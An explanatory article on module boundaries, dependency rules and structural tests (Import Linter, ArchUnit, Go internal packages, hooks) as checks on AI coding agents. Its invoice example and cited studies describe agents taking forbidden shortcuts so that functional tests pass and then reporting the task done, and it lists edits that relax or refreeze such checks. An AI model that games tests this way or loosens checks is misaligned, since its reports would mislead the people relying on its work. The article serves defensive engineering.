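# Module boundaries and structural tests as constraints on AI-written code

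## What are module boundaries, dependency rules and structural tests?

A module is a named part of a program, usually a folder or package. Its public interface is the set of functions and data types that other modules may use. Its private internals are everything else, such as helper functions, storage formats and database tables. A module boundary is the line between the two. Teams write dependency rules to specify which other modules and outside libraries a module may or may not use. They can enforce these rules with structural tests, which fail when the code breaks a rule.

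These ideas are decades old, but they have a new use now that a growing share of code is written by coding agents, which are language models that read and edit files and run commands in a loop. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites an estimate that between 22% and 29% of active GitHub projects showed traces of agent use by early 2026. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), a guide to supervising such agents, lists structural testing among the techniques that programmers long underused and are now taking up again.

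### A small web shop

Take a web shop, written in Python, with four modules:

```
shop/
  web/            pages and forms that customers see
  orders/         baskets, orders and deliveries
  billing/
    api.py        public interface
    _tables.py    internals: the invoice table
  db/             connection to the database
```

A dependency is a use of one piece of code by another. It most often shows as an import statement, a line near the top of a file that makes code from elsewhere available. When a file in orders contains the line `from shop.billing import api`, orders depends on billing. The shop's team allows these dependencies between modules and no others:

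| Module | May use |
|---|---|
| web | orders; the public interface of billing |
| orders | the public interface of billing; db |
| billing | db |
| db | no other module |

Anything else is a violation. A page in web may not query db directly, for instance, and only billing's own files may import `_tables.py`. (A file in a folder where a rule forbids it is a violation too.)

The modules form layers, meaning that dependencies run only one way, here from the pages at the top down to the database. A dependency cycle is a chain of dependencies that leads back to its starting point. If billing imported orders to print a delivery address on an invoice, the two modules would depend on each other, and neither could run without the other.

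### Why programs have boundaries

The classic argument for private internals comes from Parnas (1972), *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*. Parnas expected three benefits from dividing a program into modules: separate groups could work on it with little need to talk to each other, one module could change drastically without requiring changes to the others, and a reader could study the system one module at a time. Parnas divided the same program in two ways to show that these benefits depend on where the module boundaries are.

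The program takes lines of text and produces an alphabetical list of all their "circular shifts", the versions of each line made by moving words from the front to the end. The first division follows the steps of the work: one module reads the text, the next makes the shifts, and others sort and print them. All of them work directly on the stored text, which the program packs four characters to a machine word. The second division puts storage in a separate module. Other code gets characters from that module through functions such as `CHAR(r,w,c)`, which returns character *c* of word *w* in line *r*, and never accesses the packed text directly. Parnas then went through a list of decisions that someone might later want to reverse. Dropping the packed format would mean changing every module in the first division but only one in the second.

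Programmers still follow the resulting advice, known as information hiding: they list the design decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and build each module to hide one of them from the rest. In the shop, the billing module hides how it stores invoices.

Parnas's evidence is a worked comparison, not a measurement. A good programmer could write the program in a week or two, and Parnas called it a subjective judgement that the second version is easier to understand. The point about change, however, follows without an experiment from counting the modules whose code relies on the storage format.

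Parnas also remarked that both versions work and could conceivably be identical once translated into machine code. The division matters to the people who write, read and change the program. A test that only runs the program therefore can't reliably distinguish a well-divided program from a badly divided one.

Layering also lets a team remove the upper levels of a program and still have something that works, as long as "uses" runs in one direction. The shop's owners could, for example, build a subscription service on billing and db. A cycle between billing and orders would prevent this. Parnas called hierarchy and clean division "two desirable but independent properties", because a program can be layered and still expose every storage format. The shop therefore needs a rule about direction and another about billing's internals.

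### Architecture erosion

Agreed boundaries have to be maintained. In *Foundations for the Study of Software Architecture*, Perry and Wolf (1992) observed that programs often become brittle, or harder to change, as they evolve, and traced this partly to two problems. Architectural erosion comes from violations of the architecture, which they compared to removing load-bearing walls. Architectural drift comes from insensitivity to the architecture. It leads to disaster less often, but it obscures the system's form, which makes that form easier to violate.

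Later authors use "erosion" more broadly. *Understanding Architecture Erosion* (2021) applies the word to any divergence between the architecture a team intended and the one it has built, which is now the common meaning. Measuring that divergence is hard because it requires a record of the intended architecture. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026), a study of Java projects, found no such record for open-source projects at scale, so it counted warning signs instead, such as dependency cycles and oversized packages. A dependency rule records a small part of the intended architecture precisely enough for a program to compare it with the code.

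Erosion has ordinary causes that predate coding agents. *Why test your architecture?*, from the makers of ArchUnit, a Java library for checking architecture, describes how someone experienced draws a diagram, the project grows, people come and go, new features are added wherever they fit, and in the end everything depends on everything. Krimgen's *Enforcing Your Architecture with ArchUnit* adds time pressure, forgotten reasons for design decisions, and code editors that automatically import a class when a programmer types its name.

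### Structural tests, and an older use of the term

A structural check is any automatic check of a dependency rule or code layout. It can be done by a compiler or a linter, which is a program that scans source code for faults without running it. A structural test, or architecture test, is a structural check that a team writes as an ordinary test and keeps in the project's test suite. It examines the references in the code instead of testing whether a feature works.

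Krimgen's example is a Java program that serves employee records, in which the code that answers web requests may not use the code that reads the database. Krimgen writes this rule as a short unit test, then deliberately breaks it by creating a database object inside the class that handles requests. The test fails with a message that states the rule and lists two violations, each with its file and line number. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* describes a team at OpenAI that uses structural tests and custom linters to make its agents follow a layered architecture.

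"Structural testing" also has an older, largely unrelated meaning. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *General Principles of Software Validation* treats it as another name for white-box testing, in which the tester studies the source code and chooses inputs that will send the program down particular internal paths. *White Box Testing*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, lists the same synonym. Testers who use this method measure coverage. Statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once, branch coverage requires every outcome of every decision to occur, and path coverage requires every feasible route through a section of code to run, which the FDA guidance describes as generally not achievable. The opposite is functional or black-box testing, where the inputs come from a specification of what the program should do.

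Both of those methods run the program and look at the result. Compared with a test of module boundaries, both produce functional tests, which check what the program does rather than how its parts connect. A white-box tester could load the shop's order page with a paid invoice and then an unpaid one, reach full branch coverage, and never notice a forbidden import at the top of the file.

### How a coding agent works

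Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a coding agent that gathers context, takes an action, verifies the result and repeats these steps until the task is complete. If Claude Code is told to fix failing tests, it might run the test suite, read the errors, find and read the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again. The model chooses each step based on the result of the last one. The agent can work across the whole project and run any command its user could type, although permission settings can make it ask first.

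A coding agent has much less access to the project's history than a human developer does. People who join a team learn its architecture over weeks by reading code and talking to colleagues, whereas an agent, as Ghimire and Damian put it, starts each session without memory of the project. That is slightly too strong for Claude Code, which, according to Anthropic's documentation, can automatically save notes and load the first part of them in the next session. But an agent still needs another way to learn anything about the architecture that is in neither the code nor such notes.

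The usual way to give an agent these rules is a context file, a text file of project instructions that the agent loads at the start of a session. Claude Code reads one named CLAUDE.md. Many other agents read AGENTS.md, a shared format that more than 60,000 open-source projects use, according to its site. These files hold build and test commands, style conventions and often a description of the architecture. Surveys that Ghimire and Damian cite found architecture content in 68.1% of 2,303 context files, and in 72.6% of 328 files for Claude Code. The shop's context file might contain the sentence "Only billing may import `billing/_tables.py`." An agent that reads this sentence may follow it, but the sentence can't block an import.

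### The shortest route to a passing test

Suppose that the shop's team asks an agent to show unpaid invoices on the order page. The web module builds this page from a summary that orders returns, and displays whatever the summary contains. Billing's public interface has a function for issuing an invoice and another for recording a payment, but none that lists unpaid invoices. The agent searches the project for "invoice", finds the table in `_tables.py`, sees a column called `paid`, and adds an import to a file in orders:

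```python
from shop.billing._tables import invoices
```

A few more lines select the order's unpaid rows and put them in the summary. The agent runs the test suite. One functional test opens the page for an order with a paid and an unpaid invoice, and checks that only the unpaid one appears. That test and every other functional test pass, and the agent reports that the task is done.

The forbidden import runs because Python doesn't enforce privacy. The underscore in `_tables` is only a convention, and *The Opaque Pointer Design Pattern in Python* (2026) explains that everything in a Python module stays importable, even what its author has marked as private. Suppose billing later starts accepting payment in instalments and replaces the `paid` column with a table of payments. That change breaks a page that depends on code in another module, the same difficulty that Parnas's packed characters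 caused. If the agent had added a function `unpaid_invoices(order_id)` to `api.py` and called it from orders, the billing team would only have to rewrite the inside of that function.

A hurried person might well have written that line too, but agents have some extra reasons to. Both versions pass the tests the agent uses to decide it has finished, and the forbidden version takes fewer edits. An agent also doesn't know, in the words of *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, "which convention is load-bearing and which is just habit". In 2025, Anthropic warned users in its *Claude 4 best practices* that frontier models sometimes focus too much on making tests pass, at the expense of more general solutions.

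Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, describes a case similar to the invoice example. The context file of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, tells agents not to use another component's storage keys to change that component. In Sharma's example, an agent asked to save user preferences finds that another component already stores related settings, and reads and writes them directly instead of defining a proper interface. Sharma offers this as an illustration, based on reading the file and questioning an agent, not as a controlled result.

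The available measurements concern requirements more general than module boundaries. For *SWE-Gate*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 303 repair tasks in Python projects, each with a functional test and a separate test for a requirement of the kind human reviewers raise. When GPT-5.5 saw only the description of the fault, 54.6% of its repairs that passed the functional test also met the reviewer's requirement. When the instructions included the requirement, the share was 70.5%. These results show that code that passes functional tests can often still be unacceptable. They don't measure how often agents cross module boundaries, because the most common requirements concerned error behaviour and data schemas.

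*Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) comes closer to architecture because it assessed patches by agents, including ones running GPT-5 and Kimi-K2, against each project's design constraints. Whether a patch passed the tests was almost unrelated to whether it respected the constraints. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was at most 0.11. A language model judged which constraints each patch broke, so some of those verdicts may be wrong. Individual patches in *SWE-Milestone* (2026) fit the pattern. In one, for the Java framework Apache Dubbo, the agent identified the right logic but put it at the wrong level of the design.

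### Three separate questions

The invoice example involves three questions that people easily confuse. One is what code may refer to, which dependency rules specify. A structural test can reject the import of billing's table.

A task's edit scope is the set of files the agent may edit. Dependency rules don't determine this scope, and the two can conflict. The forbidden version of the feature changes only orders, while the clean version also needs a new function in billing. If a team had confined the agent to orders without a structural test, it would have blocked the clean version and permitted the forbidden one.

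Code can follow the structural rules and still be incorrect or unsafe. Suppose the agent adds `unpaid_invoices` to billing's public interface but forgets to check that the order belongs to the customer making the request. Every import is legal and every edit is in a permitted file, but any customer can read another customer's bills. This is a semantic defect, an error in what the code does or means, which may not show in how its modules connect.

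## How does a structural check detect a broken rule?

A structural check usually detects a broken rule without running the program. It parses the files, resolves each import to a file or library, builds a dependency graph, assigns files to modules, and compares each dependency with the team's rules.

### From import statements to a graph

Suppose the agent put its forbidden import, `from shop.billing._tables import invoices`, on line 4 of `orders/summary.py`. Parsing turns each file into a syntax tree of its statements and their parts. In the tree for `summary.py`, this line becomes an import node that holds the names `shop.billing._tables` and `invoices`. A comment containing the same words would not create an import node, so checking the tree produces fewer errors here than searching the text.

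The checker then resolves the names, which means working out which file or library each one refers to. This takes some knowledge of the language, because `from shop.billing import api` and `from shop.billing._tables import invoices` have the same form, but `api` is a file and `invoices` is a variable inside one. The agent could also have written the second import as `from ..billing._tables import invoices`, where the two dots stand for the package that contains `orders`. The checker has to resolve both spellings to `shop/billing/_tables.py`, or the agent could get around the rule by changing the spelling. It can still miss names that a program builds only while it runs, which a later section covers.

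The result is a dependency graph. Each file is a node, and each resolved import is an edge (*f*, *g*) from the importing file *f* to the imported file *g*. The agent's line adds an edge from `orders/summary.py` to `billing/_tables.py`. The checker stores the line number with the edge to print later.

Some checkers read compiled code instead. ArchUnit reads Java bytecode, the Java compiler's output, and records individual method calls, constructor calls and field accesses. An unused import does not appear in bytecode, so ArchUnit cannot report it. When code refers to a class outside the set being checked, ArchUnit looks for that class in the libraries available to the program. If it can't find the class, it records a stub with the class's name and any other details in the reference.

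### Comparing the graph with the rules

Each file *f* now needs a module *m*(*f*), which usually follows from its folder. Let *E* be the set of edges and *A* the set of allowed pairs of modules. The violations are then

```
V = { (f, g) ∈ E : m(f) ≠ m(g) and (m(f), m(g)) ∉ A }
```

In words, a violation is an edge that connects two different modules and whose pair of modules isn't on the allowed list.

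The check misses the agent's import if *A* contains the five pairs that the shop's rules seem to give: (web, orders), (web, billing), (orders, billing), (orders, db) and (billing, db). The import is from `summary.py` in orders to `_tables.py` in billing, and (orders, billing) has to be in *A* because orders may use billing's public interface.

The solution is to treat billing as two nodes, billing-api for `api.py` and billing-internals for everything else in the folder. *A* then contains (orders, billing-api) but not (orders, billing-internals). It also needs both pairs that connect the two halves of billing, because the formula no longer counts them as one module. Here is the outcome for five of the shop's edges:

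| Edge | Billing as one node | Billing as two nodes |
|---|---|---|
| `web/order_page.py` → `orders/summary.py` | allowed | allowed |
| `orders/summary.py` → `db/connection.py` | allowed | allowed |
| `orders/summary.py` → `billing/_tables.py` | allowed | violation |
| `billing/api.py` → `billing/_tables.py` | same module | allowed |
| `billing/_tables.py` → `db/connection.py` | allowed | allowed |

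The formula rejects any dependency that is not on the allowed list, including those nobody thought about. A list of forbidden pairs instead allows any dependency it doesn't include. dependency-cruiser's *Dependency cruiser rules* describes both kinds of rule for JavaScript and TypeScript programs. Its forbidden rules match pairs of file paths, so a rule can also match two files in the same module, which the condition *m*(*f*) ≠ *m*(*g*) is meant to exclude. In one example, five business components in neighbouring folders, such as search and check-out, must not use each other. A rule that forbids imports from any component folder to any component folder also reports imports within a single component. The corrected rule captures the name of the importing file's folder and excludes that folder from the forbidden targets.

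A rule can stop working without anyone noticing if files are assigned to modules incorrectly. If an agent creates a folder `shop/reports` that belongs to no module, and the checker skips unassigned files, code in that folder can import anything. Renaming a package can have a similar effect. In an example from ArchUnit's manual, someone renames the package `old` to `newer`, so a rule about `old` no longer applies to any class and can't be broken. ArchUnit therefore fails rules that match nothing by default.

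### The rule in a real tool

Import Linter, a free command-line tool for Python, reads its rules from a configuration file and calls them contracts. This is a complete configuration that protects the shop's invoice table:

```
[importlinter]
root_package = shop

[importlinter:contract:invoice-table]
name = Only billing may import the invoice table
type = protected
protected_modules =
    shop.billing._tables
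allowed_importers =
    shop.billing
```

The command `lint-imports` checks the contract. According to Import Linter's page *Protected modules*, only the listed importers and the code inside them may import a protected module directly. The agent's import is in `shop.orders`, which isn't on the list, so the command fails. It would also fail if code in the new folder `shop/reports` imported the protected module directly, and the configuration wouldn't need to change.

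The team needs more contracts for its other rules. Import Linter's page *Contract types* lists five built-in types: forbidden, protected, layers, independence (no module in a set may depend on another) and acyclic siblings (no cycles between neighbouring modules). A layers contract, for instance, would stop db from importing web. Contracts can also cover outside libraries. If only billing should use a payment library, the team can switch on a setting that includes external packages in the graph, then forbid web, orders and db from importing that library.

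### Indirect dependencies

The shop's team might also write a forbidden contract with web as the source and db as the target. Import Linter's page *Forbidden* documents that this type of contract counts indirect imports by default. Because web imports db indirectly through orders, the contract would fail immediately, even though the code breaks no rule. The option `allow_indirect_imports` restricts the contract to direct imports, the only kind the shop's rule forbids.

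The same default would cause more trouble at the invoice table. Suppose the team had used a contract of this type to forbid orders from importing `_tables`, and the agent had then chosen the clean solution of adding a function to `api.py`. An import chain would still run from `orders/summary.py` through `billing/api.py` to `billing/_tables.py`, so the check would reject the clean version along with the forbidden one. An agent that trusted the result would have no acceptable way to finish the task.

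A checker tests for indirect dependencies by computing reachability. It starts from the source files and follows every outgoing edge from each file it reaches, marking files as it visits them, until it finds a forbidden file or has no unvisited files left.

Some rules concern the whole chain of imports. In one dependency-cruiser example, files that define data schemas may import other code but must never reach the database implementation, even through a helper. Following chains from the program's entry point also helps find dead code, since any file that can't be reached is a candidate for removal. A layering rule only requires checking direct imports, because if each one runs from a higher layer to a lower one, every chain does too.

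### Cycles

A cycle can consist of several edges that may each be harmless alone. Checkers commonly find cycles by computing strongly connected components, each of which is a largest possible set of nodes that can all reach one another. Any component with two or more nodes contains a cycle. If every component has only one node, the only possible cycles are nodes that point to themselves.

Robert Tarjan's 1972 algorithm finds all the components in a single pass. It follows edges as deep as they go, numbers the nodes in the order it visits them, and keeps a stack of nodes whose component is still undecided. For each node, it records the lowest number on the stack that the node can reach. If a node can't reach any earlier node on the stack, that node and everything above it on the stack form a complete component.

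Suppose billing imports orders for the delivery address, as in the earlier example of a cycle, and the search starts at web. It numbers web 1, orders 2, billing 3 and db 4. Db has no outgoing edges, so the algorithm takes it off the stack as a component by itself. Billing has an edge back to orders, so its lowest number is 2. The lowest number for orders is also 2, which is its own number, so the algorithm takes billing and orders off the stack as one component, which is the cycle. Web remains as a component by itself.

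The result depends on whether the nodes are files or folders. dependency-cruiser's documentation describes a program in which `main/index.js` uses `utl/helper.js`, which uses `main/utl.js`. No file leads back to itself, but the folders main and utl depend on each other. The tool looks for cycles between files unless a rule sets its scope to folders. In the shop, different files may well print invoices and build order summaries, so a file-level check could miss the cycle between billing and orders.

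Finding a component is fast, but listing every cycle inside it can be slow, because the number of cycles can grow exponentially with the size of the component. ArchUnit stops after 100 cycles by default and prints at most 20 dependencies for each edge of a cycle. If a program has more cycles than the limit, a team that fixes the reported ones may find others on the next run.

### Compilers, build systems, linters and tests

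Import Linter is a separate program that somebody has to run. Some languages and build systems enforce boundaries themselves, so code that breaks a rule doesn't build.

In Go, only code under the parent of a folder named `internal` can import packages inside that folder. If the shop were a Go program with its invoice table in `shop/billing/internal/tables`, the `go` command would refuse to build orders with the agent's import. Go also rejects import cycles between packages. Java has had modules since version 9. Each module lists the packages it exports in `module-info.java`, and both the compiler and the Java runtime block other modules from accessing the rest. In Rust, a function or data type is private to its own module and the modules nested inside it, unless its author marks it `pub` or otherwise makes it more widely visible.

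Bazel, a build system for programs in many languages, assigns a visibility to each target, the unit it builds. It uses the target's own visibility setting if there is one, and otherwise the default for the target's package. If neither exists, the target is private. Bazel compares these settings with the dependencies that teams declare in build files. According to VirtusLab's *Visibility*, a chapter in a guide to Bazel, a target can be visible to everyone, to a package, to a package and its subpackages, or to a named group of packages.

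This kind of enforcement is useful with agents because they can't test code that doesn't build. If the violation had stopped the shop's code from building, the agent couldn't have run the functional test on the order page. When only a linter or structural test enforces the rule, the program still works after a violation, so the rule has an effect only if someone runs the check and acts on the result.

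Visibility is less flexible than a structural test, though. A `pub` function in Rust is open to every module that can reach it, so `pub` alone can't let `orders` use `db` while keeping `web` out. Java can export a package to named modules, and Bazel can name the permitted packages, but neither can require a calling method to have a particular annotation, for example. ArchUnit can, because its users write conditions as ordinary Java code. Its manual includes a rule that only methods marked `@Secured` may access certain data.

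dependency-cruiser shows how much the configuration of a linter matters. Each of its rules has a severity, and a rule without one gets "warn". The command prints warnings, but its exit code, the number by which other programs recognise failure, counts only violations with severity "error". A team could therefore write a correct rule, leave out the severity, and see every build succeed while the warnings pile up in a log.

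All these mechanisms can be relaxed with a small edit:

| Mechanism | What it reads | When it runs | Ways to relax it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go `internal` folders | import paths | at every build | move the code out of `internal` |
| Java modules | module declarations and references in code | at compilation and at run time | add an `exports` line, or pass `--add-exports` |
| Rust visibility | every reference to a named item | at compilation | add `pub` |
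| Bazel visibility | declarations in build files | at every build | widen the visibility, or pass `--check_visibility=false` |
| ArchUnit | Java bytecode | with the test suite | add an ignore pattern, mark a rule `@ArchIgnore`, or store the violation |
| dependency-cruiser | JavaScript and TypeScript imports | when someone runs `depcruise` | lower the severity, or store the violation |
| Import Linter | Python imports | when someone runs `lint-imports` | add the import to `ignore_imports` |

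The edits differ mostly in how much they exempt from checking and how visible they are. An entry in Import Linter's `ignore_imports` names one importing module and one imported module, unless it contains wildcards, so a reviewer can see which import is exempt. Each line in ArchUnit's ignore file is a text pattern, and if it matches a class name, it hides every violation whose message mentions that class, under every rule. Bazel's flag turns off enforcement for the entire build. VirtusLab accepts the flag for prototyping but advises teams never to commit it to shared settings.

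### Reflexion models and missing dependencies

The comparison of a drawn design with extracted code is older than any of these tools. Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan (1995), in *Software Reflexion Models*, started from the observation that engineers reason about programs with box-and-arrow sketches, and that these sketches are almost always inaccurate. Their method takes a sketch, a list of dependencies extracted from the code, and a map from source files to boxes. It sorts the arrows into three groups. If *H* is the set of arrows in the sketch and *S* the set of arrows that the code produces after mapping, then

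```
convergences = H ∩ S     in the sketch and in the code
divergences  = S \ H     in the code only
absences     = H \ S     in the sketch only
```

If the sketch contains exactly the allowed pairs, the divergences between different modules are the violations that the earlier formula finds. The formula does not cover absences.

The paper's main example is the virtual memory system of NetBSD, a version of Unix with about 250,000 lines of C in some 1,900 files. An experienced developer who didn't know this version sketched how such systems usually work, then wrote a seven-line map from the source files to the boxes in the sketch. One line assigned every file with "pager" in its name to a box called Pager. The tool took twenty seconds to compare the sketch with more than 15,000 calls in the code. The sketch showed calls from Pager to the file system, but the tool found calls only in the opposite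 direction. The developer studied these unexpected calls and concluded that the file system contained optimisations that relied on information from Pager.

In that case the error was in the sketch, not the code. Murphy and colleagues intended the method for understanding a program, so an engineer would correct the sketch or the map and run the comparison again. At Microsoft, an engineer did this several times a day for four weeks before restructuring the spreadsheet program Excel, and produced a map of almost 1,000 entries. A team that uses a structural test makes the same comparison but assumes the rules are right, which makes sense only once the team has settled on them. A surprising violation in an old codebase can still mean the rule is out of date.

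The method was also used to check designs. It exposed a few calls that broke the layering of a program-restructuring tool, and it showed that a 6,000-line subsystem from an industrial partner matched its design documents completely. These are reports of experience without a comparison group, so they show that the method can work on large programs but not how much time it saves.

Most rule checkers report only the divergences. All five of Import Linter's built-in contract types forbid something, and none requires an import to exist. ArchUnit can turn a component diagram into a rule, but the rule only flags accesses that have no arrow in the diagram. This is reasonable for rules like the shop's, which list what a module *may* use, so web breaks no rule if it never calls billing directly.

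A missing dependency is a fault when the design requires it. For example, every page in the shop might have to use a shared module that checks who is logged in. dependency-cruiser has a separate category of required rules for this. In its documentation's example, every controller (code that handles requests) must depend on a common base controller. Such a rule would catch a page that never refers to the login module, but not one that imports the module and fails to call it at the right moment.

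### Baselines

When a team first applies a rule to an old program, it may find hundreds or thousands of violations, too many to fix immediately. The team can store these in a list, called a baseline, so that the check fails only on new violations. How well this works depends on what the baseline stores and how the check compares it with the current code.

Suppose three files (`orders/refunds.py`, `orders/history.py` and `web/receipts.py`) already import the invoice table when the shop's team adopts its rule. An agent then cleans up `refunds.py` and adds the forbidden import to `summary.py` in the same change.

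```
baseline:                refunds, history, receipts
after the change:        history, receipts, summary

comparison of counts:    3 before, 3 after     passes
comparison of lists:     summary is new        fails
```

If a check stores only the total number of violations, fixing one lets a new one pass undetected. A check that compares lists removes the baseline violations from the current ones and fails if any remain. arch_test, a library for the Elixir language, compares lists in this way.

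ESLint's *Introducing bulk suppressions* (2025) describes an arrangement between the two. ESLint, a widely used JavaScript linter, stores a separate violation count for each rule in each file. Counts like these would let the shop's check catch the agent's change, because `summary.py` goes from zero violations to one. The check would still miss a swap within one file, where someone replaces a forbidden import with another that breaks the same rule. A count also can't identify which violations are new, so if a file had two suppressed errors and now has five, ESLint reports all five.

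A check that uses a list of known violations has to recognise them after the surrounding code changes. Line numbers are unreliable for this because adding a line at the top of a file shifts everything below it. ArchUnit ignores line numbers by default and treats two violations as the same if their other details match. Those details include method names, so renaming a method can make an old violation look new. A list of file pairs avoids that problem but is less precise. Once the list has an entry for `orders/history.py` using `_tables.py`, an agent can add ten more queries on the invoice table to `orders/history.py` without the check reporting a new violation.

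Baselines also go out of date. If the entry for `refunds.py` stays on the list after the agent's fix, someone can put the forbidden import back and the check will pass. ArchUnit automatically removes fixed violations from its store if the team lets it update the file. arch_test shrinks its baseline when a developer reruns the tests with an update flag. godep-cruiser (2026), a small checker for Go, fails when an entry no longer matches any violation. Import Linter does the same by default with the exceptions in `ignore_imports`, so whoever fixes an import also has to delete its exception.

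The command that creates a baseline can usually overwrite it too. With ArchUnit, the setting `freeze.refreeze=true` records all current violations and reports success. By default, ArchUnit won't create a missing baseline file, so an automated build can't accept every violation just because the file is gone. *Flink architecture tests*, the instructions for developers of the large open-source data-processing system Apache Flink, tells them to rework their change first, and to ask for a better rule if they think the check is mistaken. If they still need to record the violation, they switch on refreezing, run the tests once and switch it off again. Refreezing records every current violation of the rule, so a developer who means to accept one can accept several unless someone reads the change to the baseline file.

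## How are structural checks built into a coding agent's work?

Teams can build structural checks, and the rules behind them, into an agent's work at several points, from the instructions it reads first to the merge of its code.

*Harness engineering for coding agent users*, by Birgitta Böckeler of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, classifies such controls by when they act and how they work. Guides steer the agent before it acts, while sensors check its work afterwards and help it correct itself. Either can be computational or inferential. Computational controls are ordinary programs, such as linters, that run in milliseconds to seconds and give reliable results. Inferential controls rely on a language model's judgement, so they cost more and their answers can vary. The shop's context file is an inferential guide, the `lint-imports` command is a computational sensor, and a second model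 reviewing the agent's change is an inferential sensor. A script that creates the folders for a new module would be a computational guide.

Böckeler thinks teams need both guides and sensors, because an agent with only sensors keeps repeating the same mistakes, and a team with only guides never finds out whether its rules worked.

The shop's team could act on the unpaid-invoices change at six points:

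| Point | What the agent receives | Can it go on after breaking the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Before work starts | the rule as text | yes |
| During generation | no message, but some continuations are unavailable | no, if the limit covers the rule |
| After an edit | the check's output | yes |
| Before it finishes | the check's output, as a new task | it has to try again, up to a limit |
| At the commit | an error from the commit command | it can keep editing, but can't commit unless it skips the check |
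| At the merge | a log or review comments, if it has access to them | it can keep working, but a required check keeps the change out |

### Instructions before the work starts

Angular Architects' *AI-Assisted Coding*, a tutorial from a training company for the web framework Angular, puts only the most important prohibitions and some references in `AGENTS.md`, because text that is always in the model's input costs money and distracts from the task. The full rules are in separate documents, which the agent reads when, for example, a task involves module boundaries. One rule tells the agent to copy the structure of a few good existing features, which the tutorial describes as surprisingly effective.

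Angular Architects' second tutorial, *Architecture Beyond Layers*, tests how much the wording matters. In its example program, "stores" hold data and may not use each other, while "coordinators" combine data from several stores. A structural test identifies both by the endings of their file names. The prompt asks the agent to rename `SummaryCoordinator` to `SummaryStore`, which makes the file break the rule against stores using each other without changing what it does.

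When the instructions stressed that these endings mattered, the agents read the architecture documents and warned the user before changing anything. When the wording was weaker, they went ahead with the renaming. A structural test then caught the violation, and the agent offered to undo its work. The tutorial doesn't name the models or say how many times it ran the prompt, so it can't show how often agents behave this way. It still shows why a team might want a check even for a well-documented rule.

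### Limits on generation

A language model produces text as a series of tokens, each a word or part of a word. In constrained decoding, a program checks each token the model proposes and rejects it if the text so far could no longer become valid code. The model must then choose another token, so the invalid code is never written and there is no error message.

This works best for rules that the program can check against the text already written. If a variable holds a number, the program can reject an operation that only works on strings. Rules about the structure of the whole codebase are harder to check. For example, whether an import completes a dependency cycle depends on other files, including ones the agent may be about to change.

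A simple import rule is in between. After the agent writes `from shop.billing.` in a file in orders, a constraint could prevent it from continuing with `_tables`. The agent could write `api` instead, but `api.py` has no function that lists unpaid invoices. The constraint can't make the agent go to another file to add one, and only forces it to finish a line that it started for another purpose.

In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) measured how models perform when a constraint also rejects valid code. They tested an existing constraint program for TypeScript that enforces syntax and types but doesn't support imports, user-defined types, or calls to functions defined further down. Six models from 2023 and 2024, with 2 to 34 billion parameters, attempted short programming problems with and without it. In almost every setting, the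 models solved more problems without the constraint. Qwen-2.5-32B, the best of the six, solved 82.3% of one set without the constraint and 72.3% with it.

In one of these problems, a model tried to call a function `isPalindrome`, which it would have defined further down, and the constraint rejected the call. The model had already written `is`, so it continued with `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. The program had no type errors but gave wrong answers. In other cases the model repeated itself until it ran out of time.

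Biagiola and colleagues also tested a constraint that accepted every valid file in TOML, a simple configuration format. It raised the share of exactly correct files from 31.3% to 48.1% for Gemma-2-2B, the smallest model, but made no difference for the much larger and newer Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B, which rarely made syntax errors. They then made the constraint incomplete by forbidding the optional space before an equals sign, and Qwen's share of exactly correct files fell from 62.5% to 1.9%.

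Today's strongest models therefore probably gain little from constraints on syntax, and they could lose a lot if a constraint is incomplete. The TypeScript program also couldn't enforce the shop's rules, because it doesn't support imports. For module boundaries, it is more practical to let the agent write the code and then check it.

### A check after each edit

The team can use a hook, a command that the agent's software runs at a fixed point in its work, to run a structural check after the agent saves the forbidden import in `orders/summary.py`. The agent then reads the output before it chooses its next step. But the import is already in the file, and the agent can edit other files before dealing with it.

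Letting an agent keep editing after a violation is useful because a legitimate change can break a rule halfway through. For example, if an agent moves a function from orders to billing, its first edit may create a cycle that the second one removes. A check that reversed every edit that broke a rule would make such changes harder.

A check that runs this often also has to be fast. VirtusLab's *Why architecture tests?* recommends 5 to 15 rules that catch the most common violations by AI, with a total run time under ten seconds. The team can run these rules in the agent's loop or before pushing code, and run the complete set later.

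### A check before the agent may finish

A stop hook runs when the agent treats its task as complete. In the setup that Angular Architects describe, the hook starts a script that runs a linter and the structural tests. The linter includes Sheriff, which enforces boundaries between folders. If a check fails, the script returns the output to the agent as its next task. The slower unit tests and the build run only when someone requests the full set of checks.

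In the shop example, the agent can't report success as soon as the functional tests pass. The hook runs `lint-imports`, the command fails, and the agent has to work on `summary.py` again. But the tutorial limits the repetitions to three in the coding tool Cursor, so an agent that fails every time can still stop with the violation in place.

Hook details vary between agents, and a mismatch can disable a check. Claude Code blocks and tries again when the hook returns exit code 2. Cursor requires exit code 0 even after a failure and reads a message from the output instead. Many linters return exit code 1 for a violation, so a hook that only passes on the linter's code may not block anything. Angular Architects solve this with one shared script for the checks and a small adapter for each agent. They also found that Cursor reports when the hook runs, whereas Claude Code shows nothing unless there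 is an error. A team should therefore test its hook by deliberately breaking a rule once.

### Repair instructions in failure messages

A sensor's message becomes part of the text from which the model chooses its next step, so its wording matters. The structural tests in Angular Architects' second tutorial print only the two files involved. For the shop, such a message would be:

```
orders/summary.py -> billing/_tables.py
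```

This identifies the dependency, but not the reason for the rule or an acceptable alternative. The agent could remove the import and query the invoice table through db, which orders is allowed to use. The check would pass, but the order page would still break if billing replaced the `paid` column. A message with a repair instruction can prevent this:

```
orders/summary.py, line 4, imports billing/_tables.py.
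Only billing may use the invoice table.
To fix this, call a function in billing/api.py. If no function
returns what you need, add one there and write a test for it.
Do not query the invoice table through db.
Do not change the import rules.
```

The team can print this text from the hook's script or from a structural test. The team has to write it in advance, so the advice must suit every violation of the rule. Bad advice would lead every agent that breaks the rule to the same wrong fix.

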